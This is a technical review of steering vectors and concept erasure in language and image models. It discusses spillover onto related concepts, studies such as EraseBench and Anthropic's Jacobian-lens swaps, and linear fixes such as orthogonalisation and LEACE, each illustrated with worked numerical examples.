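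Two measurements predicted how reliably steering worked. Each training pair contains a response with the behaviour and one without it, and the concept vector is the average difference between their activations. The first measurement is how well the pairs agree, and steering was more reliable when the individual differences had a high cosine similarity with this average. The second is how far apart the two groups of activations are along the vector, relative to the spread within each group.

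Averaging can cancel the target concept when pairs differ in opposite directions. Suppose half of the pairs differ by (1, 0.2) and the other half by (−1, 0.2). The average is (0, 0.2), because the large differences in the first number cancel and the small shared difference in the second remains. Each pair's difference has a cosine of only about 0.2 with this average. If the first number measured the target behaviour and the second measured something incidental, such as politeness, subtracting the average would change the tone without affecting the target behaviour.

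Braun concludes that steering vectors fail when no single direction approximates the behaviour well. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), a shorter paper version of the work, also attributes the failures to behaviours without a coherent direction.

Braun computed vectors from seven types of training prompt. Vectors for the same behaviour pointed in different directions, yet they performed about equally well and tended to succeed or fail on the same question sets. So several directions can change a behaviour, each with its own overlaps with other concepts. A researcher who tested only the effect on the target would have no reason to prefer the direction that affects other concepts least.

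*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) compares 24 pairs of contrasting concepts and finds that difference-of-means steering works when the concept lines up with the directions the model uses to score tokens. If the vector points towards unrelated tokens, the changes are unpredictable. Cosine similarities between the vectors of related concepts would not reveal these side effects.

### One vector with four effects

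The arithmetic in the earlier examples assumes that doubling a vector roughly doubles its effect, and that adding two vectors combines their effects. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) constructed counterexamples to both assumptions in common language models.

One experiment used a single trained vector v and four trained strengths, α₁ to α₄. Adding α₁v steers the model towards one task, such as writing with negative sentiment, while α₂v, α₃v and α₄v steer it towards three others. These four vectors differ only in length. The other experiment used two trained vectors that each steer the model towards a different task. Adding both at once steers it towards a third task, unrelated to either.

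Neither result is mysterious in a network with thresholds. Suppose a later layer has three neurons that together compute

ReLU(α − 1) − 2 ReLU(α − 2) + ReLU(α − 3)

where α is the strength of the vector. The result is 0 up to α = 1, rises to 1 at α = 2 and returns to 0 at α = 3. A network with four such groups, each tuned to a different range, could respond to one direction in four ways. Similarly, a neuron that computes ReLU(x + y − 1.5) stays at zero when either x or y is 1 and the other is 0, but becomes active when both are 1. It could start a third behaviour that neither vector produces alone.

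These experiments limit what we can predict from the two studies of adjectives. Each study used a single strength, about a third of the length of the word's vector, so the relationship they found between cosine and spillover may not hold at other strengths. The same problem appeared in practice in the earlier test on Llama-2-7B-chat, where writing ability was intact at one strength and collapsed at a higher one.

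One objection is that Hewitt's vectors are artificial. He found them by gradient descent, which adjusts a vector step by step until the model produces the desired text, with a penalty for straying too far from the model's usual predictions. A search through thousands of dimensions may find combinations that ordinary text never produces. Hewitt replies that averages of activations are also unnatural, and that trained vectors steer better than averages do. He invites anyone who thinks the distinction matters to define "natural" precisely and show that the definition rules out his examples.

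Hewitt proves that directions with several unrelated effects exist, but not that difference-of-means vectors are often among them, and he accepts that some directions may behave linearly. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla examined 950 concepts in one Gemma model and found that steering vectors almost never broke down into the features that a sparse autoencoder had labelled with the same concept. A vector can therefore change a behaviour without matching another method's representation of it.

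### Swapping France for China

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that swap one concept for another inside the company's Claude models. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, gives an example in which researchers asked a model for France's capital, language, continent and currency. They made the same edit for every question, replacing the vector for "France" with the one for "China", and the model answered "Beijing", "Chinese", "Asia" and "Yuan".

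These vectors are not differences of means. For each layer, the researchers estimate how a small change in an activation h affects the model's final activations, at the same token and at later ones, and average this over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

Multiplying J by the weights that turn final activations into token scores gives one vector for each token in the vocabulary. On average across contexts, the vector for "France" is the change that most directly makes the model more likely to output "France", now or later. The researchers call the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table of such derivatives.

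To swap source vector s for target vector t, they first find the amounts a and b for which as + bt comes closest to the activation h. They then exchange the two amounts:

h′ = h − (as + bt) + (bs + at)

Everything in h that is perpendicular to both vectors stays the same.

A made-up example shows why this does less damage than subtraction. Suppose an activation consists of four numbers, which measure how much it concerns countries in general, France in particular, China in particular, and the question being asked. The France vector is s = (1, 1, 0, 0) and the China vector is t = (1, 0, 1, 0). Their cosine similarity is 0.5. A token about France has the activation (1, 1, 0, 0.5).

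Subtracting s leaves (0, 0, 0, 0.5), which keeps the question but removes the country it was about. For the swap, a = 1 and b = 0, and the result is (1, 0, 1, 0.5). China replaces France, and the general idea of a country remains because t restores the part that the two vectors share, as adding "woman" did in the "king" example.

The swap also adjusts to each token. If an activation contains neither France nor China, a and b are both zero and the swap changes nothing, whereas constant subtraction would still change the activation. Because the researchers fit both vectors together, the overlap between them does not cause a false reading. In the example, the token has nothing to do with China. The original activation still has a dot product of 1 with the China vector, but the fitted amount b is zero.

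*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) offers a reason why one vector can work in so many contexts. Averaging over prompts favours directions whose effects grow through the layers and stay similar across contexts, because effects that differ between contexts largely cancel out. The paper also proves that the selected directions may account for very little or a great deal of the variation in activations.

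The swap does not always succeed. In a larger test, the researchers used four countries, four months, four animals and four number words, and asked four kinds of question about each category. The expected new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials (40 per cent), and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swap worked best for countries and worst for number words. It failed most often when the original concept was only weakly aligned with its vector before the edit.

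Even replacing an entire activation does not guarantee the right answer. In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced a model's whole activation at "Germany" with its activation at "France". Across 12 models, such swaps produced the intended change, such as giving the capital as Paris instead of Berlin, in a median of 55 per cent of cases. An incomplete concept vector cannot explain the failures, because the whole activation was replaced. Some of the information may already have moved to other tokens. The models and questions differ from Anthropic's, so the success rates are not directly comparable.

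### How much of a concept vector does the work

Anthropic's researchers also compared their vectors with difference-of-means vectors. They used 90 questions that require an unstated intermediate step, such as identifying a country before answering a question about it. For each intermediate concept, they averaged activations over prompts that implied it and subtracted the average over all the intermediates. They then split each resulting vector into a sum of up to 25 Jacobian-lens vectors and a remainder.

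The lens part accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, but swapping it alone produced the expected new answer in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder alone did so in 28 per cent. That rate fell to 6 per cent when the researchers also held the concept's lens components at their original values, so that later layers could not rebuild them.

Most of a difference-of-means vector may therefore contribute little to such answers. Subtracting the whole vector still removes that part, which may serve other purposes. This could cause spillover even when the contrast set is good.

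Removing only the lens part is also less thorough. The researchers gave a model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" at the tokens of the question that followed. When asked to name the language, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence inserted into the passage.

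The edit was precise because it changed one use of the information and left others untouched. It would not have stopped the model from writing in Spanish. An edit with few side effects can mean that the concept was separate from neighbouring concepts, or that much of the concept remained in the activation.

In another experiment, researchers removed concepts without replacing them. At each token, they projected out the ten most active lens vectors, except those for words the model was about to write. Most predictions in ordinary text changed little. When a prediction depended on the wider passage, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of a botanist, the model continued fluently but generically, having lost something close to the subject of the text. The deleted vectors often represented that subject or something related to it, so the loss came largely from direct removal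 rather than spillover from a neighbouring concept.

### Error or inference

Some side effects are what a sensible edit should produce. In another Anthropic experiment, researchers asked a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. When they swapped "spider" for "ant" in the model's internal representation, the answer changed from 8 to 6. They had edited only the animal, but 8 would have been the wrong answer for an ant.

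The researchers checked whether swapping the spider vector for another animal's changed the answer only because the spider vector contained some of the number 8. Over a set of similar questions, they compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network, which suggests that the model first represented the new animal and then worked out the number of legs.

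Kozlowski and colleagues similarly suggest that the overlap between adjectives may be a "feature" and not a "bug", because it records how qualities go together in human judgement. They found that whitening the embeddings, which removes correlations across the whole vocabulary, lowered the average match between the axes and people's ratings by about 20 per cent, so separating the concepts made the model's representation less like the human one.

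Their argument draws on a 1980s view of neural networks, that overlapping representations let a network generalize. If the model learns something new about beautiful things, some of it should carry over to soft ones. Simple statistics support this up to a point. Suppose people's ratings for "beautiful" and "soft" correlate at 0.5 across many words, with both scales adjusted to the same spread. Learning that an unknown object is one unit more beautiful should then raise the best linear estimate of its softness by half a unit. A beauty vector with a cosine of 0.5 to the softness vector would make the same adjustment.

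A piano's wood and metal already determine how hard it is, so learning that it is beautiful should barely change our estimate of its hardness. A fixed vector applies the average association between beauty and softness to every word, including words for which it is wrong. One could test this by comparing the effect on individual words. If the spillover were a correct inference, making a sword more beautiful should increase its "softness" less than the same change would for a blanket. If it came only from overlap between the concept vectors, the initial shift would be the same for both.

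Human associations can also be wrong, as with the word vectors that linked women to homemaking. If a model's association matches human judgement, that supports the claim that the model learned it from people, but it doesn't show that the association holds in a particular sentence.

Training experiments suggest that human associations explain only part of spillover. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) changed models' traits through prompts and further training instead of vectors. With supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example responses, the pattern of spillover correlated at 0.32 with the way related traits go together in people. It correlated more strongly, at 0.58, with general drift, meaning changes that occurred regardless of the trait being trained.

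The spillover was also asymmetric. The effect of training trait A on trait B poorly predicted the effect of training B on A, with a correlation of only 0.18 for fine-tuning, although it reached 0.56 for a form of reinforcement learning. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it cannot account for this difference alone. Steering experiments could report the effects of A on B and B on A separately to test whether steering vectors show the same asymmetry.

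Human judgement gives a clearer standard for the subject of a sentence. Royalty and personhood are correlated across words, so learning that an unknown thing is not royal might slightly lower the chance that it is a person. But someone who learns that a queen has lost her throne still knows she is a person. A subtraction that removes the person along with the royalty applies the average correlation even though the sentence already establishes that its subject is a person.

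## Concept erasure in image models and its effect on similar concepts

Image models allow a more direct test than language models do of whether removing one concept also removes others that resemble it, because seeing whether a picture still contains a tiger is easier than deciding whether a text has lost its subject, which often takes judgement. Researchers can generate thousands of pictures, use a separate network to identify what each one shows, and count how often the subject is missing.

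### When a vector for stripes also encodes red

Nicolson and colleagues built Elements, a collection of artificial images, to study entanglement under controlled conditions. Each image contains several simple objects, and the researchers set each object's colour, brightness, size, shape, texture and position. They also choose which properties occur together in training and which ones define each class, and therefore should determine the network's answers. These facts are hard to establish for a collection of photographs.

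If a vector for stripes also encodes red, it can reverse the explanation of a network's decision. The usual method for testing how a concept affects a class moves each image's activation a tiny step along the concept's vector and counts how often the class's score rises. Suppose the score rises by 1 for each unit of red and falls by 0.5 for each unit of stripes. If the stripes vector has a stripes component of 0.8 and a red component of 0.6, the score changes by −0.4 + 0.6 = 0.2 for each unit moved along it. The score rises for every image, so stripes appear to count in favour of the class when they count against it.

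A concept vector can also encode position. If the stripes are always on the left of the example images, the vector may represent stripes on the left instead of stripes in general. Nicolson and colleagues also re-examined a use of concept vectors in skin cancer diagnosis. They found that entanglement made the explanations impossible to interpret, and that using a different contrast set substantially changed what a vector meant.

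### From subtracting vectors to erasing concepts

Those experiments used networks that classify pictures, but in networks that generate them, the damage is visible in the output. Most of the studies below use Stable Diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in a few dozen steps until a picture matching the prompt remains. Developers may want such a model to stop producing nudity or copying a living artist's style but otherwise work as before. Attempting this is called concept erasure.

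Most of these methods change the model's weights rather than subtracting a vector from its activations. One common method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), is fairly close to subtraction. To erase cats, it compares the model's predictions with and without the word "cat" in the prompt, then trains the model to remove the difference. But training can change the response to each prompt differently, whereas constant subtraction removes the same vector every time. So although erasure experiments can suggest that a model represents cats and panthers partly together, steering a language model may not cause the same amount of damage.

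### What disappears along with cats

In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) used their benchmark, EraseBench, to test five erasure methods on more than 100 concepts. They wrote over ten prompts for each concept and generated ten pictures per prompt, then used CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, to check whether the concept appeared.

The table gives the share of pictures in which CLIP recognised each concept before and after the researchers erased "cat". UCE calculates new weights from a formula, while Receler adds small layers and trains them against prompts designed to bring the concept back.

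| Concept | Intended result | Original model | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | remove | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| kitten | remove | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.02 |
| panther | keep | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.15 |
| lynx | keep | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| tiger | keep | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| house | keep | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The drop in recognition for kittens is intended, since a kitten is a cat, but the drops for panthers and lynxes are side effects. ESD halved the recognition of panthers but barely affected tigers, so membership in the cat family alone doesn't determine the damage. Receler removed cats most thoroughly and also did the most harm to the other animals. None of the three methods affected houses.

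After erasing "cat" with another method, MACE, the researchers asked for an image of a tiger on a rocky outcrop with mountains and a blue sky. The result matched part of the prompt, but the animal was missing, which is very close to the effect in the queen example. The researchers also had a model answer questions about many such images, including whether the requested object was there. For concepts that look like the erased one, the score on these questions fell from 89 per cent to 67 per cent with MACE and to 80 per cent with UCE.

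Erasing a concept can affect other concepts that do not look like it. Erasing "lock" with ESD lowered the recognition of keys from 0.98 to 0.59, and erasing "sun" lowered the recognition of the moon from 0.73 to 0.62. Locks and keys often appear together, so this fits the theory that networks share directions between concepts that co-occur. Alternatively, CLIP may recognise a key more easily when there is a lock in the picture.

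CLIP is also an imperfect measure. It recognised only 37 per cent of the original model's pictures of goats, for example, and it can miss a loss of quality when the subject is still recognisable. The researchers therefore asked 11 people to compare the original model's pictures of concepts that should have survived with those made after erasure with UCE. The participants preferred the original model's pictures for overall quality and found fewer distortions in them.

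### How far the damage spreads

In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) measured how erasing one concept affects others, using 25 concepts in five groups: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. They erased one concept at a time, generated 500 pictures of each of the 25, and counted how often the correct label was among an image classifier's top five predictions.

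Erasing a concept mostly damaged related concepts. Erasing "English springer", a spaniel breed, substantially reduced recognition of the other dogs but barely affected most vehicles and instruments. Erasing concept A could also harm B more than erasing B harmed A, an asymmetry that cosine similarity alone could not predict.

Oboes and bell cotes, small structures that hold church bells, were exceptions. Images of them got worse whichever concept the researchers erased. The classifier already recognised only about 60 per cent of the original model's images of these objects, so even a small change to the weights may have been enough to make them unrecognisable.

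Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, found much wider damage. They combined 79 everyday objects with sizes, colours and materials to make 5,056 prompts, such as "a small red wooden car", and tested six erasure methods. According to CLIP, the original model produced the requested concept in about 92 per cent of the cases that erasure should have left alone. After erasure, this fell to between 53 and 67 per cent, depending on the method. As in the other studies, concepts closer to the erased one were damaged more, but the average drop seems too large for the damage to be confined to a few neighbours.

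The prompts may explain part of the difference. After erasure, a model might still draw a car but no longer make it small, red and wooden, and a test that uses only the prompt "a house" would not detect this. The number of erased concepts also matters, because damage that is local after one erasure can become widespread after several. When Bui and colleagues used UCE to erase five unrelated classes, such as churches and parachutes, recognition of five other classes fell from 97.6 to 49.5 per cent.

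Saha and colleagues also report cases where erasing one concept seems to damage another because the two share a property. Erasing "red car" affected red buses, much as subtracting a vector for royalty affected persons in the queen example. The subject can also disappear while its property remains. After they erased "couch", a prompt for a blue couch and a potted plant could produce a blue plant. Such misplaced properties increased by 17 to 26 per cent, depending on the method.

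Erasing a general concept often left specific examples of it intact. After the researchers erased a category such as "vehicle", the model still produced members such as cars in more than 80 per cent of cases across six categories. A model can therefore stop responding to a category's name without losing its information about the members.

### Replacing a concept with a close relative

Erasure methods usually train the model to treat the unwanted concept as something else, often an empty prompt. Bui and colleagues tested whether the choice of replacement affects the damage to other concepts. For one concept in each of the five groups, they compared seven replacements: a synonym, two close relatives, a broader category, two unrelated concepts and the empty prompt.

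Replacing the erased concept with a synonym did the least damage to similar concepts but also removed the least, because the model went on drawing nearly the same thing. Replacing it with an unrelated concept damaged similar concepts about as much as replacing it with the empty prompt. A broader category, such as "dog" for "English springer", still harmed other breeds. The best replacements were close relatives that were not synonyms, such as "Clumber spaniel" for "English springer" or "moving van" for "garbage truck".

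This resembles swapping France for China in a language model, which kept the general idea of a country. An English springer and a Clumber spaniel have even more in common than France and China, so the model has to change less. An empty prompt adds nothing back, so it is the closest counterpart to plain subtraction.

Bui and colleagues developed a method that automatically searches for a suitable replacement. When five classes were erased at once, a classifier recognised the other five 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 79.9 per cent for the best earlier method. The erased classes were absent from the classifier's top five guesses in 95.7 per cent of pictures, slightly fewer than with several rival methods. In a later version of Stable Diffusion, recognition of the preserved classes fell from 98.2 per cent before erasure to 83.4 per cent after it. The ten classes are quite different,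 including a fish, a golf ball and a petrol pump, so the test does not measure how well the method protects closely related concepts.

### The trade-off between removal and preservation

One could instead give the method a list of similar concepts to protect. When Amara and colleagues erased "cat", adding tigers and panthers to this list improved the pictures of those animals, though some distortions remained. But the more similar concepts they protected, the less completely the method erased "cat".

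In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) studied this trade-off in 13 methods. Nine edit the model's weights, and four intervene while it generates a picture. They used each method to erase dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles, one at a time, though one method could not handle castles. They then generated pictures from prompts that named the target, and from prompts for its neighbours and for unrelated concepts.

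They also tested whether the model would still draw an erased concept when the prompt mentioned only things associated with it. They collected words that often accompany the target in picture captions, such as "jockey", "saddle" and "racetrack" for a horse, and used them to write prompts that never named the target. The original model drew a recognisable horse for 75.5 per cent of these indirect prompts. After erasure with ESD, 33.5 per cent still produced a horse, compared with 20 per cent of the prompts that used the word "horse". ESD had trained the model only on the name, so the erased animal was more likely to appear when the prompt left the name out.

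The table shows average percentages over the five targets for six of the methods. The last two columns compare recognition with the original model's.

| Method | Target removed when named | Target recovered indirectly | Neighbours kept | Unrelated concepts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6 | 10.5 | 88.6 | 99.3 |
| SEOT | 82.6 | 24.5 | 85.1 | 98.7 |
| ESD | 80.7 | 20.9 | 80.6 | 97.0 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5 | 9.0 | 71.5 | 99.4 |
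| SLD | 99.6 | 0.5 | 58.8 | 89.1 |
| STEREO | over 98 | 3.5 | 18.0 | 70.8 |

None of the 13 methods averaged more than 90 per cent removal while keeping more than 80 per cent of the neighbours. TRUST, which changes only the neurons most associated with the target, came close, with 94.2 per cent removal and 76.4 per cent of the neighbours kept. SAFREE most resembles projecting out a vector, since it moves the prompt's representation away from a set of directions for the target. It averaged 91.4 per cent removal and kept 64.7 per cent of the neighbours. Some of that loss occurred because the researchers included subtypes such as dog breeds when defining the directions to remove.

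To measure entanglement, Wang and colleagues recorded 50 activations for each concept in a middle layer. They counted a horse activation, for example, as overlapping if an activation for a similar concept was at least as close to it as two typical horse activations are to each other. The overlapping share was 0.89 for dogs, 0.81 for horses and 0.27 for castles. STEREO preserved fewer similar concepts as this share rose, from 32 per cent for castles to 2 per cent for dogs.

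Results for five more targets, including snakes and cars, gave weaker support for a link between overlap and damage. As overlap rose from 0.37 to 0.83, the average share of neighbouring concepts that four methods preserved fell only from 65.0 to 58.8 per cent. Overlap also does not explain all of STEREO's damage, because STEREO preserved only 27 per cent of unrelated concepts when it erased horses.

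Three individual erasures did pass both thresholds: castles with SEOT and AdvUnlearn, and snakes with ESD. Castles and snakes were the two targets with the least overlap, as the theory predicts. But two of the three erasures look less successful with indirect prompts. The original model drew castles for only 9.5 per cent of these prompts, and SEOT reduced that to 6.5 per cent. For snakes, the figure was 6.0 per cent before ESD and 6.8 per cent after it. Only AdvUnlearn clearly removed its target with both direct and indirect prompts, leaving castles in 1 per cent of the pictures from indirect prompts.

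Erasing a concept also damaged similar concepts in FLUX, a newer image model than Stable Diffusion 1.4. ESD removed dogs at similar rates in both models, 75 per cent in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 78 per cent in FLUX, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 kept 93.5 per cent of neighbouring concepts while FLUX kept 35.6 per cent. FLUX still kept 96.9 per cent of unrelated concepts. The researchers had to adapt ESD to FLUX, so the comparison does not show that newer models are more entangled. Their measure of overlap also did not work on FLUX.

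### Whether overlap makes the trade-off unavoidable

Wang and colleagues argue that no future method can escape the trade-off, because it follows from the overlap itself. They treat each concept as a region of activation space, containing the activations of all prompts that produce a picture of it. They then extend each region by a small margin. The entanglement coefficient κ is the share of the target's extended region that also belongs to other concepts' extended regions. Their result is

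γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L

where ε is the highest probability with which any prompt may still produce the target after erasure, and γ limits how far erasure moves the activations of other concepts' prompts on average. L is the most that the probability of a concept can change per unit of movement.

If a prompt always produced a horse before erasure, erasure must lower the probability of a horse from 1 to at most ε, so the prompt's activation must move by at least (1 − ε)/L. If a share κ of the other concepts' prompts lies in the overlap, their activations must move at least as far, which gives the average above. With the researchers' estimate of L = 0.174 and ε = 0.05, each horse activation must move by at least about 5.5. With κ = 0.81, the activations for other concepts would move by at least 4.4 on average.

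The average in the second step requires the share of the other concepts' prompts that lie in the overlap. The step makes the doubtful assumption that this share equals κ, the share of the target's region that lies in the overlap. Suppose the target's region has a volume of 1, the other regions have a combined volume of 10, and the overlap has a volume of 0.8. Then κ is 0.8, but if the other prompts are spread evenly, only 8 per cent of them lie in the overlap, and the guaranteed damage is a tenth of what the formula gives. For dogs, the assumption would require 89 per cent of all other prompts to fall in a region shared with dogs, even though those prompts include unrelated concepts such as cacti and volcanoes.

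Because of the margin around each region, a positive κ also does not prove that erasure must disturb neighbouring concepts. Suppose horses occupy the stretch from 0 to 1 on a line and donkeys the stretch from 1.1 to 2. With a margin of 0.2 the two regions overlap, yet no activation belongs to both animals. An edit could move everything below 1.05 and leave every donkey activation where it was. Wang and colleagues assume that points in the margin must move as far as the target's own activations, but the continuity they appeal to does not guarantee this.

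Even a valid bound would apply to movement in activation space, not to lost pictures. L limits how much a given movement can change a picture but sets no minimum, so a donkey's activation could move a long way and still produce a donkey.

The best numerical support for the formula comes from STEREO, where the movement of neighbouring activations rose almost in proportion to κ. But STEREO measured overlap in one layer and movement in another, while the theorem applies to a single layer. In the layer where movement was measured, castles overlapped with their neighbours slightly more than cats did (0.39 versus 0.36), but erasing castles moved their neighbours a third as far as erasing cats moved theirs.

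Some of the trade-off depends on what counts as a neighbour. Wang and colleagues count labradors, beagles and puppies as neighbours of "dog" that a good method should keep, while Amara and colleagues count beagles and puppies as dogs that it should remove. A labrador is a dog, so no method could remove every dog and keep the labradors, however the model represented them. The conflict is less obvious in the experiments because CLIP gives each picture a single label, so a picture labelled "labrador" does not count as a dog. By Amara and colleagues' standard, STEREO's near-total loss of dog breeds would be mostly a success. The panthers that disappeared along with the cats are better evidence of entanglement, because a panther is not a kind of domestic cat.

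## Linear corrections: better contrasts, orthogonalisation and covariance

Erasing a concept from an image model did the least harm when a closely related concept replaced it. Subtracting a concept vector also replaces one thing with another. Subtracting a difference of means once from the average of the texts with the concept gives the average of the contrast set. In the queen example, the monarch texts averaged (1, 1, 0.5). Subtracting the vector built against mixed texts turns this into (0, 0.2, 0.1), the average of the recipes, weather reports and news. The choice of contrast set therefore also determines what the subject turns into.

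Several remedies for the loss of the subject use only linear algebra. They differ in which direction they subtract and how they set the amount.

### Closer contrasts and centring

The simplest remedy is to match the contrast texts to the texts containing the concept, so that subtraction cancels whatever they share. In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) computed vectors for 27 concepts from matched pairs of words, such as a verb and its past tense. They point out that subtracting within a pair mechanically cancels large components common to both words. Similarly, contrasting the queen with non-royal people cancelled the person component.

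The two sides of a contrast can be matched too closely. Suppose an activation has three numbers, which measure how much it concerns canines in general, dogs in particular and wolves in particular. A dog is (1, 1, 0) and a wolf is (1, 0, 1), so "dog minus wolf" is (0, 1, −1). Subtracting that from the dog gives (1, 0, 1), which is a wolf. Projecting it out gives (1, 0.5, 0.5), halfway between the two animals. The general canine content survives both edits, but neither produces (1, 0, 0), a canine of no particular kind. Subtracting the same vector from a fox, which is also (1, 0, 0), gives (1, −1, 1), which adds wolf content to a sentence that mentioned neither dogs nor wolves.

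Contrasting the concept with many relatives reduces this problem. With ten other canines, each with its own component, subtracting the resulting vector from the dog leaves the canine component at 1, the dog component at 0 and the other ten at 0.1 each, which is close to a generic canine.

Centring subtracts the average over a whole list of concepts, which removes whatever the concepts have in common, such as the general mathematics component in Gangloff's vectors. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) uses centring to remove a different shared component. CLIP represents pictures and text in separate regions of one space, so the paper centres both sets of representations before comparing them.

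How much centring preserves depends on which concepts are in the list. If the list contains only canines, subtracting the centred dog vector from the representation of a dog leaves roughly an average canine. If the list contains equal numbers of animals, tools and countries, the result is an average of all three, and most of the information about the animal is lost. Neither centring nor matching helps when the overlap is in the model itself.

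### Keeping chosen neighbours fixed

If a researcher can name the concepts to protect and has a vector for each, a formula can remove one concept while leaving the scores for the others unchanged. Let c₁, c₂ and so on be vectors of length 1 for the concept to remove and its neighbours. Place them side by side as the columns of a matrix C, and let G = CᵀC, which is the table of all their cosine similarities. To remove concept i from an activation h, we need a new activation r that is as close to h as possible and satisfies

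cᵢ·r = 0 and cⱼ·r = cⱼ·h for every other j

Any part of the edit perpendicular to all the concept vectors would make it longer without changing a score. The shortest edit is therefore a weighted sum of the columns, and we can write r = h − Cx, where x is the list of weights. The edit has to lower score i by cᵢ·h and the other scores by nothing. If eᵢ is a list with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere, this condition is Gx = (cᵢ·h)eᵢ. Solving for x gives

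r = h − (cᵢ·h) C G⁻¹ eᵢ

In the earlier example of overlapping directions, let the royalty vector a = (1, 0) be the concept to remove and the person vector b = (0.6, 0.8) the neighbour to keep. The monarch activation h = a + b = (1.6, 0.8) scores 1.6 on both. Projecting out a gives (0, 0.8), which cuts the score for b to 0.64. In the formula, C G⁻¹ eᵢ is (1, −0.75), so the corrected removal subtracts 1.6 times that vector and gives (0, 2), which scores zero on a and still scores 1.6 on b.

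The corrected edit is 1.25 times as long as the projection, with a length of 2 instead of 1.6. With one neighbour at cosine similarity c, the factor is 1/√(1 − c²). It rises to about 3 at a cosine of 0.943, the value for warmth and empathy in Qwen3-8B. The longer the edit, the more it disturbs concepts the researcher did not list.

Protecting several moderately close neighbours can lengthen the edit as much as protecting one very close neighbour. The edit becomes 1/√(1 − R²) times as long, where R² is the share of the target vector's squared length that some combination of the neighbours can reproduce. Ten mutually perpendicular neighbours, each with a cosine of 0.3 to the target, together reproduce 90 per cent of that squared length, so protecting all ten makes the edit 3.2 times as long.

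Close neighbours also make the result more sensitive to errors in the vectors, because the corrected removal relies on the small difference between two nearly parallel vectors. For warmth and empathy, most of that difference would be noise if the vectors came from only eight stories per side.

Canizales and colleagues propose a more general version of the formula that can erase several concepts at once. They use it to find which concepts an image classifier depends on, by erasing sets of concepts drawn from a vocabulary of 150 to 300 and checking whether the classifier's answer changes. If two concept vectors are identical, G has no inverse, so their version uses the nearest equivalent to an inverse. In that case it removes half of the score, a compromise between erasing one concept and keeping the other.

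The formula holds the score for b at 1.6, but that score may be inflated. An activation containing only b scores 1 on b, and the other 0.6 came from a because the two vectors overlap. To keep the score at 1.6 after removing a, the formula has to produce (0, 2), which equals 2.5 copies of b minus 1.5 copies of a. This is correct if later layers use the score itself, but if they respond to the amount of b in the activation, the formula has made b too strong.

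### Making all the vectors perpendicular

*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* changes the vectors before anyone uses them. For concepts that are either present or absent, its starting vectors are differences of means, up to their length. It then adjusts all of them together to minimise

L + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²

Here each row of C is one concept vector, L measures how well the vectors still fit the activations, and I is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The second term is zero when every vector has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others. The constant α sets the weight of this term.

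The researchers tested this with two image classifiers on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled for 40 attributes. After 300 rounds of adjustment, the vectors were almost perfectly perpendicular. To measure how well each vector still detected its concept, the researchers used the probability that a picture with the concept scores higher than one without it. The average probability usually rose at first, then settled slightly below its starting value.

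The average combines gains for some concepts with losses for others. In one classifier, the vector for "pale skin" improved the most and the vector for "young" worsened the most. When α was too large, detection dropped sharply on average, because almost any set of perpendicular directions satisfies the second term, even a meaningless one.

Two further experiments tested the vectors in use. In the first, the researchers added the "necktie" vector to an image generator's representation of a face. The original vector added moustaches and eyeglasses as well as a necktie, while the perpendicular one added a necktie and little else. The evidence is a few example pictures.

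The second experiment is closer to subtraction. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise blond hair after stamping a date on 40 per cent of the blond pictures and 0.5 per cent of the others, so it learned to rely on the stamp. They also added a white box to half of the stamped pictures and a tenth of the rest, which entangled the box with the stamp. Removing the original stamp vector from the activations raised accuracy slightly on stamped pictures but clearly lowered it on clean ones. Removing the perpendicular vector gave good accuracy on both.

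In that experiment, the researchers had combined two unrelated things, the box and the stamp, so separating them lost nothing. Warmth and empathy may share a direction because the model uses a single direction for both. Suppose a method made their vectors perpendicular by turning each about 35 degrees away from the other. Projecting out the new warmth vector would lower the original warmth score by about 67 per cent and the original empathy score by about 33 per cent, compared with 100 and 89 per cent for the old vector. The new vectors would have a cosine of zero, but the network would still represent the concepts as before, so removing one vector would still damage the other concept and would no longer completely remove its own.

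### Erasing a concept with the least change

Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, but the remedies so far treat a change of a given size as equally important in every direction. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each coordinate of the activations varies and how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together.

Belrose and colleagues used this matrix in *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure. They required that no number in the edited activation have any covariance with the concept's label. This is equivalent to preventing every linear score from predicting the label better than a fixed guess. Among all linear edits that achieve this, LEACE changes the activations the least on average. For a yes-or-no concept with difference of means v, the solution reduces to

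r = h − k v, where k = vᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / (vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

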